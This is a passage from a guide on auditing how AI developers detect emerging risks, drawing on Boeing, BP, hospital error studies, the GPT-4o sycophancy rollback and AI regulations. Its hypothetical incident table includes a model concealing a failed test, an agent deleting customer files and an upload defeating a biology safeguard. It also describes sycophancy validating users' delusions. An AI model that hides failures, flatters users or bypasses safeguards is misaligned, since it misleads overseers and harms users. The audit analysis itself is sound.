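A year later the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, when the panel was still at work. The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who was acting for the regulator to approve a 737 MAX, even though the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards. The panel had warned of this kind of pressure. In the same month as the proposed fine, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Neither decision shows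 whether staff trust Speak Up more than they did in 2023, and Boeing could find that out only by asking them again.

### Lawyers, observers and cost

A company's lawyers may influence what its staff tell an auditor. Some Boeing interviewees said the company's legal department had briefed them beforehand. A briefing can be harmless, such as one explaining that attendance is voluntary, but it can also lead people to say little. Tarnwell's auditor should ask for a copy of any briefing and ask interviewees how they understood it.

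At BP, a company lawyer sat in on interviews with senior refinery managers and with any other manager who wanted one. No lawyer or union official attended the interviews with hourly workers. The lawyer's presence might have made managers sound more positive. The anonymous survey helps check this, because managers at Toledo were also much more positive than workers when they answered in private.

The survey also helps to check whether BP skewed the choice of interviewees. The Baker Panel's staff chose hourly workers to interview from lists that BP and the main union had compiled together, except at Cherry Point, where the workers had no union and BP compiled the list alone. BP could have left its critics off that list. But 74% of Cherry Point's workforce answered the survey, and their answers, like those of the interviewees, were more favourable than the answers from other refineries.

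People also behave better when they know that someone is watching. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic sensors to count how often staff at a Canadian hospital used hand-cleaning dispensers. Staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Executives at Tarnwell could likewise invite more disagreement than usual while the auditor is in the room. It helps to attend several meetings, because a performance is tiring to keep up, and to read the records of meetings held before the audit was announced. If a chair cuts off someone who raises a doubt even with the auditor present, the auditor can give that a lot of weight.

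Both reviews took about a year or more, and an AI developer may release several new models in that time. Confidentiality agreements also kept the Boeing panel from using assistants to gather evidence. A smaller audit still takes a lot of time. If each of 60 one-hour interviews at Tarnwell needs another five hours for arranging, writing up and coding, the total is 360 hours, or nine weeks of one person's time. The auditor would probably learn more by doing 45 interviews and using the 90 hours saved to check whether the events people described took place.

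## Records that show when a risk was first noticed

Dated records can settle conflicting accounts of a warning. They can also show things that nobody would mention in an interview, such as a warning from someone who has since left the company or a decision that everyone involved has forgotten.

### Where a search for new risks leaves traces

Six kinds of internal record are especially useful. (Other documents come up later, with the methods for combining them with surveys.)

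| Record | What the auditor can date | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | When the firm formally recognised a risk | Staff may have seen the risk long before |
| Near-miss report | An event that could have caused harm but did not | Many people report only actual harm |
| Escalation ticket | When a doubt went to someone senior, and when that person replied | People can close a ticket without solving the problem |
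| Minutes | Who heard about a risk and what they decided | The writer may leave out disagreement |
| Red-team notes | What testers saw before anyone knew whether it mattered | The notes may never leave the testing team |
| Decision not to act | Who accepted a risk, and why | Often nobody writes it down |

Near misses reveal a danger before it hurts anyone, but staff have to know to report them. In *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals*, some interviewed staff thought they needed to document only harmful errors.

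When a firm decides not to act on a risk, the lack of a record of that decision can matter a great deal later. OpenAI faces lawsuits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The suits allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police about the alleged shooter, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company flagged the ChatGPT conversations but did not warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). A note written at the time, recording who made the decision and why, would be much better evidence than anyone's recollection now.

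### Four measures, worked on ten incidents

Suppose Tarnwell had ten incidents last year, and the auditor traced each through the records. The numbers are days relative to the incident, so −90 means 90 days before it. A reply counts only if it gave the person a decision or a reason.

| Incident | First written warning | First raised by | Added to register | Decision | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
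| 1. Agent deletes a customer's files | −90 | Engineer | −80 | −60 | Yes |
| 2. Model shows one user's text to another | −200 | Safety staff | −190 | −175 | Yes |
| 3. Long upload defeats a biology safeguard | −140 | Engineer | +3 | +5 | No |
| 4. Model gives a wrong drug dose | −60 | Safety staff | −50 | −45 | Yes |
| 5. Agent orders the wrong goods | None | Support staff | +2 | +4 | – |
| 6. Cloned voice fools a bank | −75 | Sales staff | +6 | +10 | No |
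| 7. Model conceals a failed test | −30 | Engineer | +4 | +6 | No |
| 8. Filter hides a crisis helpline's number | −20 | Support staff | −15 | −10 | No |
| 9. Agent posts a password | None | Safety staff | +1 | +3 | – |
| 10. Model writes working malware | −300 | Safety staff | −280 | −270 | Yes |

Five of the ten incidents (1, 2, 4, 8 and 10), or 50%, had a cause that was on the register beforehand. If the entry for the malware incident was only "misuse of the model", a strict auditor would not count it, and the share would be 40%.

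This measure has a serious flaw, because good safeguards lower it. Suppose a firm faces 100 hazards in a year and has 80 of them on its register. Its safeguards stop 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, so it has 28 incidents, only eight of which (29%) had a cause on the register. A firm that listed 40 of the 100 hazards and stopped none would score 40%. Auditors can correct this by adding the events that safeguards caught, which would give the first firm its proper score of 80%.

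Eight incidents had a written warning. The times from first warning to decision were 10, 15, 25, 30, 30, 36, 85 and 145 days, with a median of 30 days and a mean of 47. The auditor should also report that in three cases the decision came only after the incident.

The auditor should also count warnings that still await a decision, since leaving them out makes a slow firm look fast. If a ninth warning has waited 200 days so far, the auditor can enter it as "at least 200". The median is still 30 days, but the auditor can't calculate the mean until the firm decides on that warning.

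**The share of entries raised by someone outside the safety team** is six of ten here, or 60%, which looks healthy. But all three warnings from safety staff reached the register before the incident, compared with two of the five from everyone else. This difference could easily be luck. If five of the eight warnings had reached the register in time at random, all three from safety staff would have been among them 18% of the time. Still, the difference gives the auditor a reason to ask how an engineer or a salesperson gets a risk onto the register.

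**Share of concerns that got an answer.** Four of the eight people who gave a warning (50%) received a reasoned reply. Counting the ticket system's automatic receipts as answers could raise the share to 100%. In the helpline case, Tarnwell made a decision ten days before the incident but never told the support worker who had raised the problem. One nurse in the medication-error interviews had reported an error once or twice and never learned what the administration did about it.

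Warnings that preceded incidents are a biased sample, because they exclude warnings about dangers that never materialised. The auditor should therefore also apply the last three measures to a random sample of tickets from the same year.

### Why counts mislead

Counting reports alone can mislead, because a team with many reported errors would look dangerous and a team with few would look safe. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, started from roughly that assumption and expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer drug errors.

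She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a questionnaire about their units. The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit, and they found more errors in units with better questionnaire scores. The error rate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff and 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed. Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain the result.

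Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. Two further findings support her conclusion. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while the correlation for errors that also appeared in the charts was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

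With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate errors made from errors detected, so her study does not show that the open units were safer. Better attitudes do not always go with higher error counts. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* reviews six studies of medication errors, and in four of them better attitudes went with fewer errors. But three of those four relied on nurses' own accounts of errors, so shared-method bias may have influenced the results.

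In *Relationships between nurse managers’ work activities, nurses’ job satisfaction, patient satisfaction*, two hospitals recorded nearly 10 and 15 times as many medication errors as a third. A gap that wide is more likely to come from how staff record errors than from how they treat patients.

### How many injuries go unreported

Researchers can measure under-reporting more directly when there is a second record of the same events. In 2008 Tahira Probst and two colleagues did this for 37 construction companies whose 2,400 workers were building a semiconductor factory. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes how Probst's team compared the injury log that US law requires with claims to the project's insurance programme. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* reports that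 81% of the injuries that belonged in the log were missing from it in companies with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% in companies with a good one.

If two such companies each had 100 injuries, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the other 53. Even if the first company had 200 injuries, it would log only 38 and still look safer.

The insurer knew about these injuries, which means that workers had reported them and the companies then failed to record them. Washington State University's *Accident under-reporting and safety climate*, a page from Probst's laboratory, distinguishes this failure from an earlier one, when a worker decides not to tell the employer. An auditor should check for both. At Tarnwell, an engineer might never mention strange model behaviour, or might mention it to a manager who never logs it.

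Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies of whether workers report their injuries or illnesses. The share who did not ranged from 20% to 91%, partly because the studies measured different things. The lowest figure was for carpentry apprentices and covered any injury in their lives so far. The highest was the share of nursing-home workers with back pain who made no compensation claim. The evidence on safety climate was mixed. In one study of veterans' hospitals, staff who thought management gave priority to workers' safety were *less* likely to report.

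*Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 872 nurses at a Chinese hospital for infectious diseases. The nurses recalled 747 exposures to blood or other fluids in the past year and had not formally reported 373 of them, about half. Nurses who rated the safety climate more highly were less likely to leave an exposure unreported. The ratings and the recalled exposures came from the same questionnaire, so shared-method bias may explain part of this relationship. Night-shift workers and staff without permanent contracts under-reported more.

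Rewards can make underreporting worse. Moore and colleagues describe an earlier study of a manufacturer in which 30% of workers said they had lost working time or been restricted in what they could do because of an injury, but only 5% had an injury in the official log. Senior managers had set unrealistic targets for the number of recorded injuries.

### More danger or more candour?

Tarnwell's staff report strange model behaviour 40 times in one year and 100 times in the next. The models may have become more dangerous, or staff may have become more willing to report. The auditor should first check how much use of the models grew, because twice the use could produce twice the reports without any other change. The auditor can then look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations.

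| Further evidence | If danger rose | If candour rose |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that software detects automatically | More of them | About the same number |
| Serious incidents, which are hard to hide | Rise with the minor ones | Stay level while minor reports rise |
| People who report | Mostly those who reported before | Many who never reported before |
| Delay between an event and its report | Little change | Shorter |

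None of these is decisive, and both explanations can be true at once. A more precise method is to plant known faults in internal tests and see how many staff report. The number of reports is roughly the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so:

estimated events = reports / share of planted faults that staff report

Suppose the auditor plants 20 faults each year, and staff report five of them in the first year and ten in the second. Dividing the 40 real events reported in the first year by 0.25 gives an estimate of 160 events, and dividing the 100 reported in the second year by 0.5 gives 200. Reports rose by 150%, but the estimated number of events rose by only 25%, and the rest of the increase came from better reporting. These estimates are very rough because only 20 faults were planted each year. They also assume that staff notice and report planted faults as often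 as real ones. Tarnwell should tell its staff in general terms that it plants faults, or they may feel tricked.

### Tracing one risk backwards: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In backward tracing, an auditor starts from something that went wrong and follows the records back to the first sign of it. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a good example because the company's account of it was unusually frank. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

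Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The March emails come from a *New York Times* article that The Star republished as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving and change its standing instructions late that night |
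| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| Before 24 April | Some expert testers say that the model feels "slightly off" |
| March | Users email OpenAI's leaders about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT |
| No date given | Staff discuss the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" |

The March emails predate the April update, so they concern an earlier version of the model. They are still relevant because people wrote that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. That should have made anyone who read the emails curious about how the model was treating users.

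OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with other users'. Both gave good results, but neither could detect sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, even though its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch" because users who tried it liked it. It calls this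 the wrong decision but does not name who made it, which an auditor would need to know.

OpenAI's account says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. According to The Decoder's summary of its reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone warned before release that this version was too sycophantic, and management went ahead because users came back more often. Both accounts agree that people inside the company had doubts and that the A/B test outweighed them, but they differ on whether anyone had specifically warned of sycophancy. If nobody had, OpenAI's main problem was what it tested for; otherwise, it was how managers treated a clear warning. The testers' original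 notes from before 24 April could probably settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

The company said it would change several things:

- Problems with a model's behaviour can block a release, even if A/B tests look good.
- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some users will be able to volunteer to try certain updates early.
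- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

An auditor could check the first of these by asking for a release that OpenAI has since delayed because of testers' doubts.

The case also shows a weakness in one of the four measures, the time from warning to decision. OpenAI would score very well on it even though its first decision was wrong, because it decided what to do about the testers' doubts before the launch and began to reverse the update within four days of starting the release.

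Hindsight is the main danger in tracing a failure back through the records. If testers say that every new version feels slightly off, the remark doesn't help identify a bad one, and it stands out afterwards only because that version failed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An auditor could remove the dates and names from the testers' notes on all five and ask an outsider to pick the update that went wrong. If the outsider cannot, the notes gave little warning.

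### Searching staff messages by software

The first trace of a risk is often an informal message. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, then chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, told a colleague in a chat that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. MCAS is the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes. The FAA did not see the message until October 2019, after the second crash. Such messages are also hard to interpret. Forkner's lawyer said that the simulator had been faulty, and a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

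Software can search millions of such messages for the earliest mention of a danger, warnings that nobody turned into a ticket, and questions that got no reply. Language models make this much more practical because they can detect a worry expressed without obvious keywords.

Messages about new risks are hard to find because almost all messages are about something else. If Tarnwell's 1,000 staff each send 50 messages a day for 250 working days, they send 12.5 million a year. Suppose 1,250 of these (one in 10,000) describe a possible new risk, and the software finds 90% of them.

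| Share of ordinary messages flagged by mistake | Real warnings found | False alarms | Real warnings among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,125 | About 125,000 | About 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,125 | About 1,250 | About 47% |

Even with the better software, someone would read more than 1,000 messages unrelated to risk, including some about illness, a job search or a complaint about the boss. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose company had read his private messages, partly because the courts had not established whether the company warned him beforehand. Staff who fear being identified would have good reason to see a constant search as surveillance, whatever the auditor promised.

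They might also take their conversations elsewhere. US financial firms must keep staff messages about their business. In September 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined 16 firms a total of more than $1.1 billion for failing to keep most of the business messages that employees had sent by text and messaging app on personal phones. Bankers used these channels despite a legal duty to stay on official ones, so engineers at Tarnwell could too. The company's records would then become less informative, and a fall in worrying messages could be mistaken for a fall in risk.

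In an audit of risk identification, the benefits of constant searching probably don't justify the loss of privacy. A search for one incident, limited to a fixed list of work channels and a fixed period, gives the auditor most of the benefit and intrudes much less on privacy. Staff should know the rules in advance. An outside host could run the search and remove names before the auditor reads the results. Homewood and colleagues suggest that AI companies log which files a reviewer opens, mainly to protect company secrets. Staff representatives could use the same log to check that the auditor had kept to the agreed search.

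### Backdated and sanitised records

A company that expects an audit has a reason to alter its records in its favor. Someone can backdate a new entry in the risk register or remove an awkward exchange from the minutes.

Backdating a record is hardest when an outsider receives it promptly. Around 2000, many US companies secretly backdated executives' share options to days when the share price had been low. The finance researcher Erik Lie spotted this in 2005 from a pattern in share prices, which tended to fall just before the stated grant dates and rise just after them. Since August 2002, US rules had required executives to report option grants within two business days. Randall Heron and Lie found in 2007 that the pattern was much weaker after the rules changed, and most of what remained occurred between the stated grant date and the report.

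Tarnwell could get similar protection without showing its register to anyone. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different code. If Tarnwell sends the auditor a hash of the register every Friday, the auditor can later calculate the hash of the version the company produces and compare the two. A match proves that this exact file existed by that Friday, but not that its contents were true or that the company kept no second list.

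Where nobody has taken such precautions, the auditor has to rely on the timestamps that computer systems create. Some are easy to fake. In Git, the most widely used software for tracking changes to code, authors can set the date on their own changes. A server's log of when it received the change is more reliable, as are backups and emails to people outside the company. The auditor should check that several sources agree and ask about any discrepancy, such as a risk that the register dates to March but that no backup contains until September.

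Sanitised records are harder to detect because the evidence is missing. Gaps in numbering can help, since a ticket system that jumps from 4126 to 4128 has probably lost a ticket. The auditor can also compare the final minutes with earlier drafts and people's own notes. Some companies delete messages automatically. In March 2023 a US federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats it had a duty to keep for a lawsuit. Google had left employees to decide which chats to save, and many disappeared after 24 hours. Tarnwell's auditor should ask the company to suspend automatic deletion on the day it agrees to the audit, and find out what it had already deleted.

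## What AI developers must do, and what is known of their practice

Few rules yet require an AI developer to let an outsider examine how it looks for new risks. Most rules concern safety frameworks (published policies on how a developer identifies, assesses and limits severe risks), model tests, and reports of serious incidents. The European Union's rules go furthest on risk identification and culture.

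### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers these risks. Its drafters assumed that it would apply to only about five to 15 companies. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out.

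Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.1 also requires a search beyond these four, in three steps:

1. List other risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each.
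3. Decide which of them are systemic.

For the first step, companies must consider incidents, near misses, what they learn from monitoring released models, and information from the EU's AI Office. They must also draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, concentration of power and public mental health. A developer that followed this step before April 2025 would at least have had a reason to ask how an overly agreeable chatbot might affect its users.

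For the second step, the Code lists 14 model capabilities that could be sources of risk and says the list is not exhaustive. One is the ability to learn new tasks adaptively, which is close to the problem with document uploads at Tarnwell. An auditor could ask Tarnwell for the notes in which it considered that ability alongside biological risk, and check their date.

The third step lets a company drop a risk it has found. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The auditor should therefore ask for the full list from the first step, with the reasons for each deletion.

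The Code also requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This requirement is in the part about analysing risks that the company has already identified, so a company could do all its open-ended testing on biology and cyberattacks and argue that it had complied. The AI Office might disagree, since the Code tells readers to interpret it in light of its purpose.

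The Code does not direct companies to ask their staff which risks are missing. It mentions staff surveys only in Measure 8.3, under which signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture". One of the measure's seven example indicators is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's framework.

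Because the survey is only an example, a company can comply without running one. A company that does run one chooses the questions, and the Code sets no minimum response rate or pass mark. The European Commission also does not list survey results among the things a company must report to the AI Office about each model. Even a perfect result would show only that staff would speak up if they noticed something.

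Another of the seven indicators is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports appropriately. This one is easier to check against records, because an auditor can count how many concerns got a reasoned reply.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, limits the risks, uses outside assessors and governs itself. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

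The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines narrowly. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
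- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A company can satisfy this law without any process for finding a fourth way.

SB 53 protects some people who report concerns, though it does not mention culture. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, summarises the relevant clauses. Employers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. Those updates would give an auditor dated evidence of whether developers respond to concerns.

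The law covers only those employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Tarnwell that might mean the 40 safety staff and a few others. The engineer who worries about document uploads might have no right to use the channel, although older whistleblower laws could still offer some protection.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and contains similar whistleblower clauses. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. How much these audits reveal about risk identification will depend on their criteria. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company could pass without searching for unknown risks, as long as its framework didn't require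 a search.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the act, too, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports come too late to show foresight, but they create a dated record outside the company, which an auditor can compare with the risk register to see whether the company had recognised the cause beforehand.

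### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

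The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards. Until the standards are out, they will have to use other criteria, and each company's own policies will be the most readily available. The accord could still lead to real tests of risk identification if the January standards treat the search for new risks as an internal control.

| Rule | Finding risks outside a fixed list | Culture |
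|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Requires a structured search | Requires a healthy risk culture, with staff surveys as one possible indicator |
| California SB 53 | No explicit duty | Protects some staff who report dangers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on what the audits test | Protects some staff who report dangers |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires reports after incidents | Not among its main duties |
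| White House accord (voluntary) | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards |

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Because so much is left to the companies, the content of their frameworks matters. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for a definite commitment than for a statement that the company "may" do something. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

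Nine companies scored 0% on finding unknown risks before release, and none scored more than 10%. To score high, a framework had to commit the company to a search by its own staff or outsiders, and explain why the searchers had enough time, access and expertise. Amazon and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, suggested only that red teaming might turn up new risks. NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks".

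This is partly a step backwards. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and conceded that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

Meta did better on a separate criterion, monitoring for new risks after release. It scored 63% because it described periodic workshops on possible threats and promised to design tests for any new ones. But its process for adding a risk starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, which could be late.

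The study also graded what each framework said about risk culture and about speaking up.

| Company | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 75% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

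NVIDIA's score of 75% is the most interesting for an auditor of risk identification because the company promised safety drills and interviews with its engineering teams about early warning signs. Anthropic scored 90% for an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its framework, protection from retaliation, and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

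### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues warn that they graded promises, which may not match practice. A company can score well by promising a lot and doing little, or score badly because it wrote little about a good search. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card even though its framework had committed it to sharing test results. They checked whether a framework described a process but did not judge the quality of that process.

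Google DeepMind scored 0% for speaking up, but the grade covers only its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google's general code of conduct gives staff ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. An auditor should read the 0% as a gap in one document and look for the missing policy elsewhere.

SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third overall. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42 was scored generously.

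Some of the grades are now out of date. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 framework, but a new version in February 2026 dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally. Meta now refers to an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited it with more detail on identifying risks. xAI received its 50% for risk culture partly because of the employee survey, which it has since dropped from its framework. SaferAI also maintains an online ranking, which it updated in July 2026.

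Revising a framework can also make an auditor's job harder. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that could oversee its decisions. The third version refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an auditor would first have to find out whose minutes to request. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this and several other changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic did explain its 2026 revision at length. Signatories of the EU Code must now keep a changelog recording how and why they changed their frameworks, which should make it easier to tell whether a change corrects a framework or weakens it.

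### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covered more than frameworks, grading nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts assigned the grades. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section, saying that nothing had changed since the previous year.

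This was a survey of companies, so each respondent answered for thousands of colleagues. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, giving zero where it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The other five companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai) each averaged 1.0 or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy.

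All nine companies did badly on checking whether their reporting systems work. None earned a point for tracking measures such as how long investigations take, cases of retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported something. None earned a point for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation ends. A company may collect such figures privately, so an auditor should ask for them before calculating anything from the tickets.

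A company can also score highly despite a gap in its policy. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although its policy's section on AI safety concerns does not include those deadlines.

The institute says good evidence about a company's culture would be at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The index cites no such survey for any of the nine companies.

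The 70% benchmark would also mean little without a response rate. If 70% of staff answered and 70% of them agreed, the share of all staff who agree could be anywhere from 49% to 79%.

Without surveys, the index relies on cases that became public. It reports that an arbitration ruling bars a former Meta director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. A former Google DeepMind engineer says the company unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes his claim. A British judge dismissed a Google sales employee's claim that the company had punished her for reporting a manager's behaviour.

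These cases matter to anyone thinking of speaking up, but they are weak evidence of whether a company looks for new dangers in its models. Which cases are known also depends on what journalists and courts uncover. The index found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and its reviewers disagreed about how to treat the absence. A company may have no public cases because it treats staff well, because nobody dares to complain, or because few reporters cover it.

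The institute concedes that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture. An auditor can use the index to decide which policies and disputes to ask about, but the index does not measure what staff think.

### The open letter and two resignations

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed his call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

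The same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not the company's reply to Coxon.

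By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026). That does not fully address Robinson's criticism, because a company can add controls that its staff remain unwilling to use.

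### Why volunteers are leads and not measurements

The people who signed the letter or resigned in public chose to do so, and nobody knows how many colleagues agree with them. Suppose 110 of Tarnwell's 1,000 staff sign a similar letter. From the letter alone, a reader can conclude only that between 11% and 100% of staff agree with it. The share is 11% if everyone who agrees has signed, and 100% if everyone else agrees but is too busy or too frightened to sign.

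Comparing companies by their number of signatures would be no better. Two companies might each have 110 signatures, though 120 people agree with the letter at the first and 600 at the second. The second has far more worried staff, and perhaps more fear of signing. A company could also have more signatures because its staff feel safer signing, just as the better-led hospital units in Edmondson's study had more detected drug errors.

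Resignations are even harder to interpret. Someone with savings and another job offer can leave on principle more easily than someone whose visa depends on the employer. Large companies will also have more departures than small ones.

A public warning is most useful as a lead when its author was in a position to know and describes something an auditor can check. Robinson worked on safety reports, so an auditor of OpenAI could ask for two or three specific events behind the word "broken", then look for drafts, comments and decisions from the weeks when they happened. Coxon's statement that a company is not acting responsibly is a judgement, so an auditor would first have to ask what Coxon saw and when.

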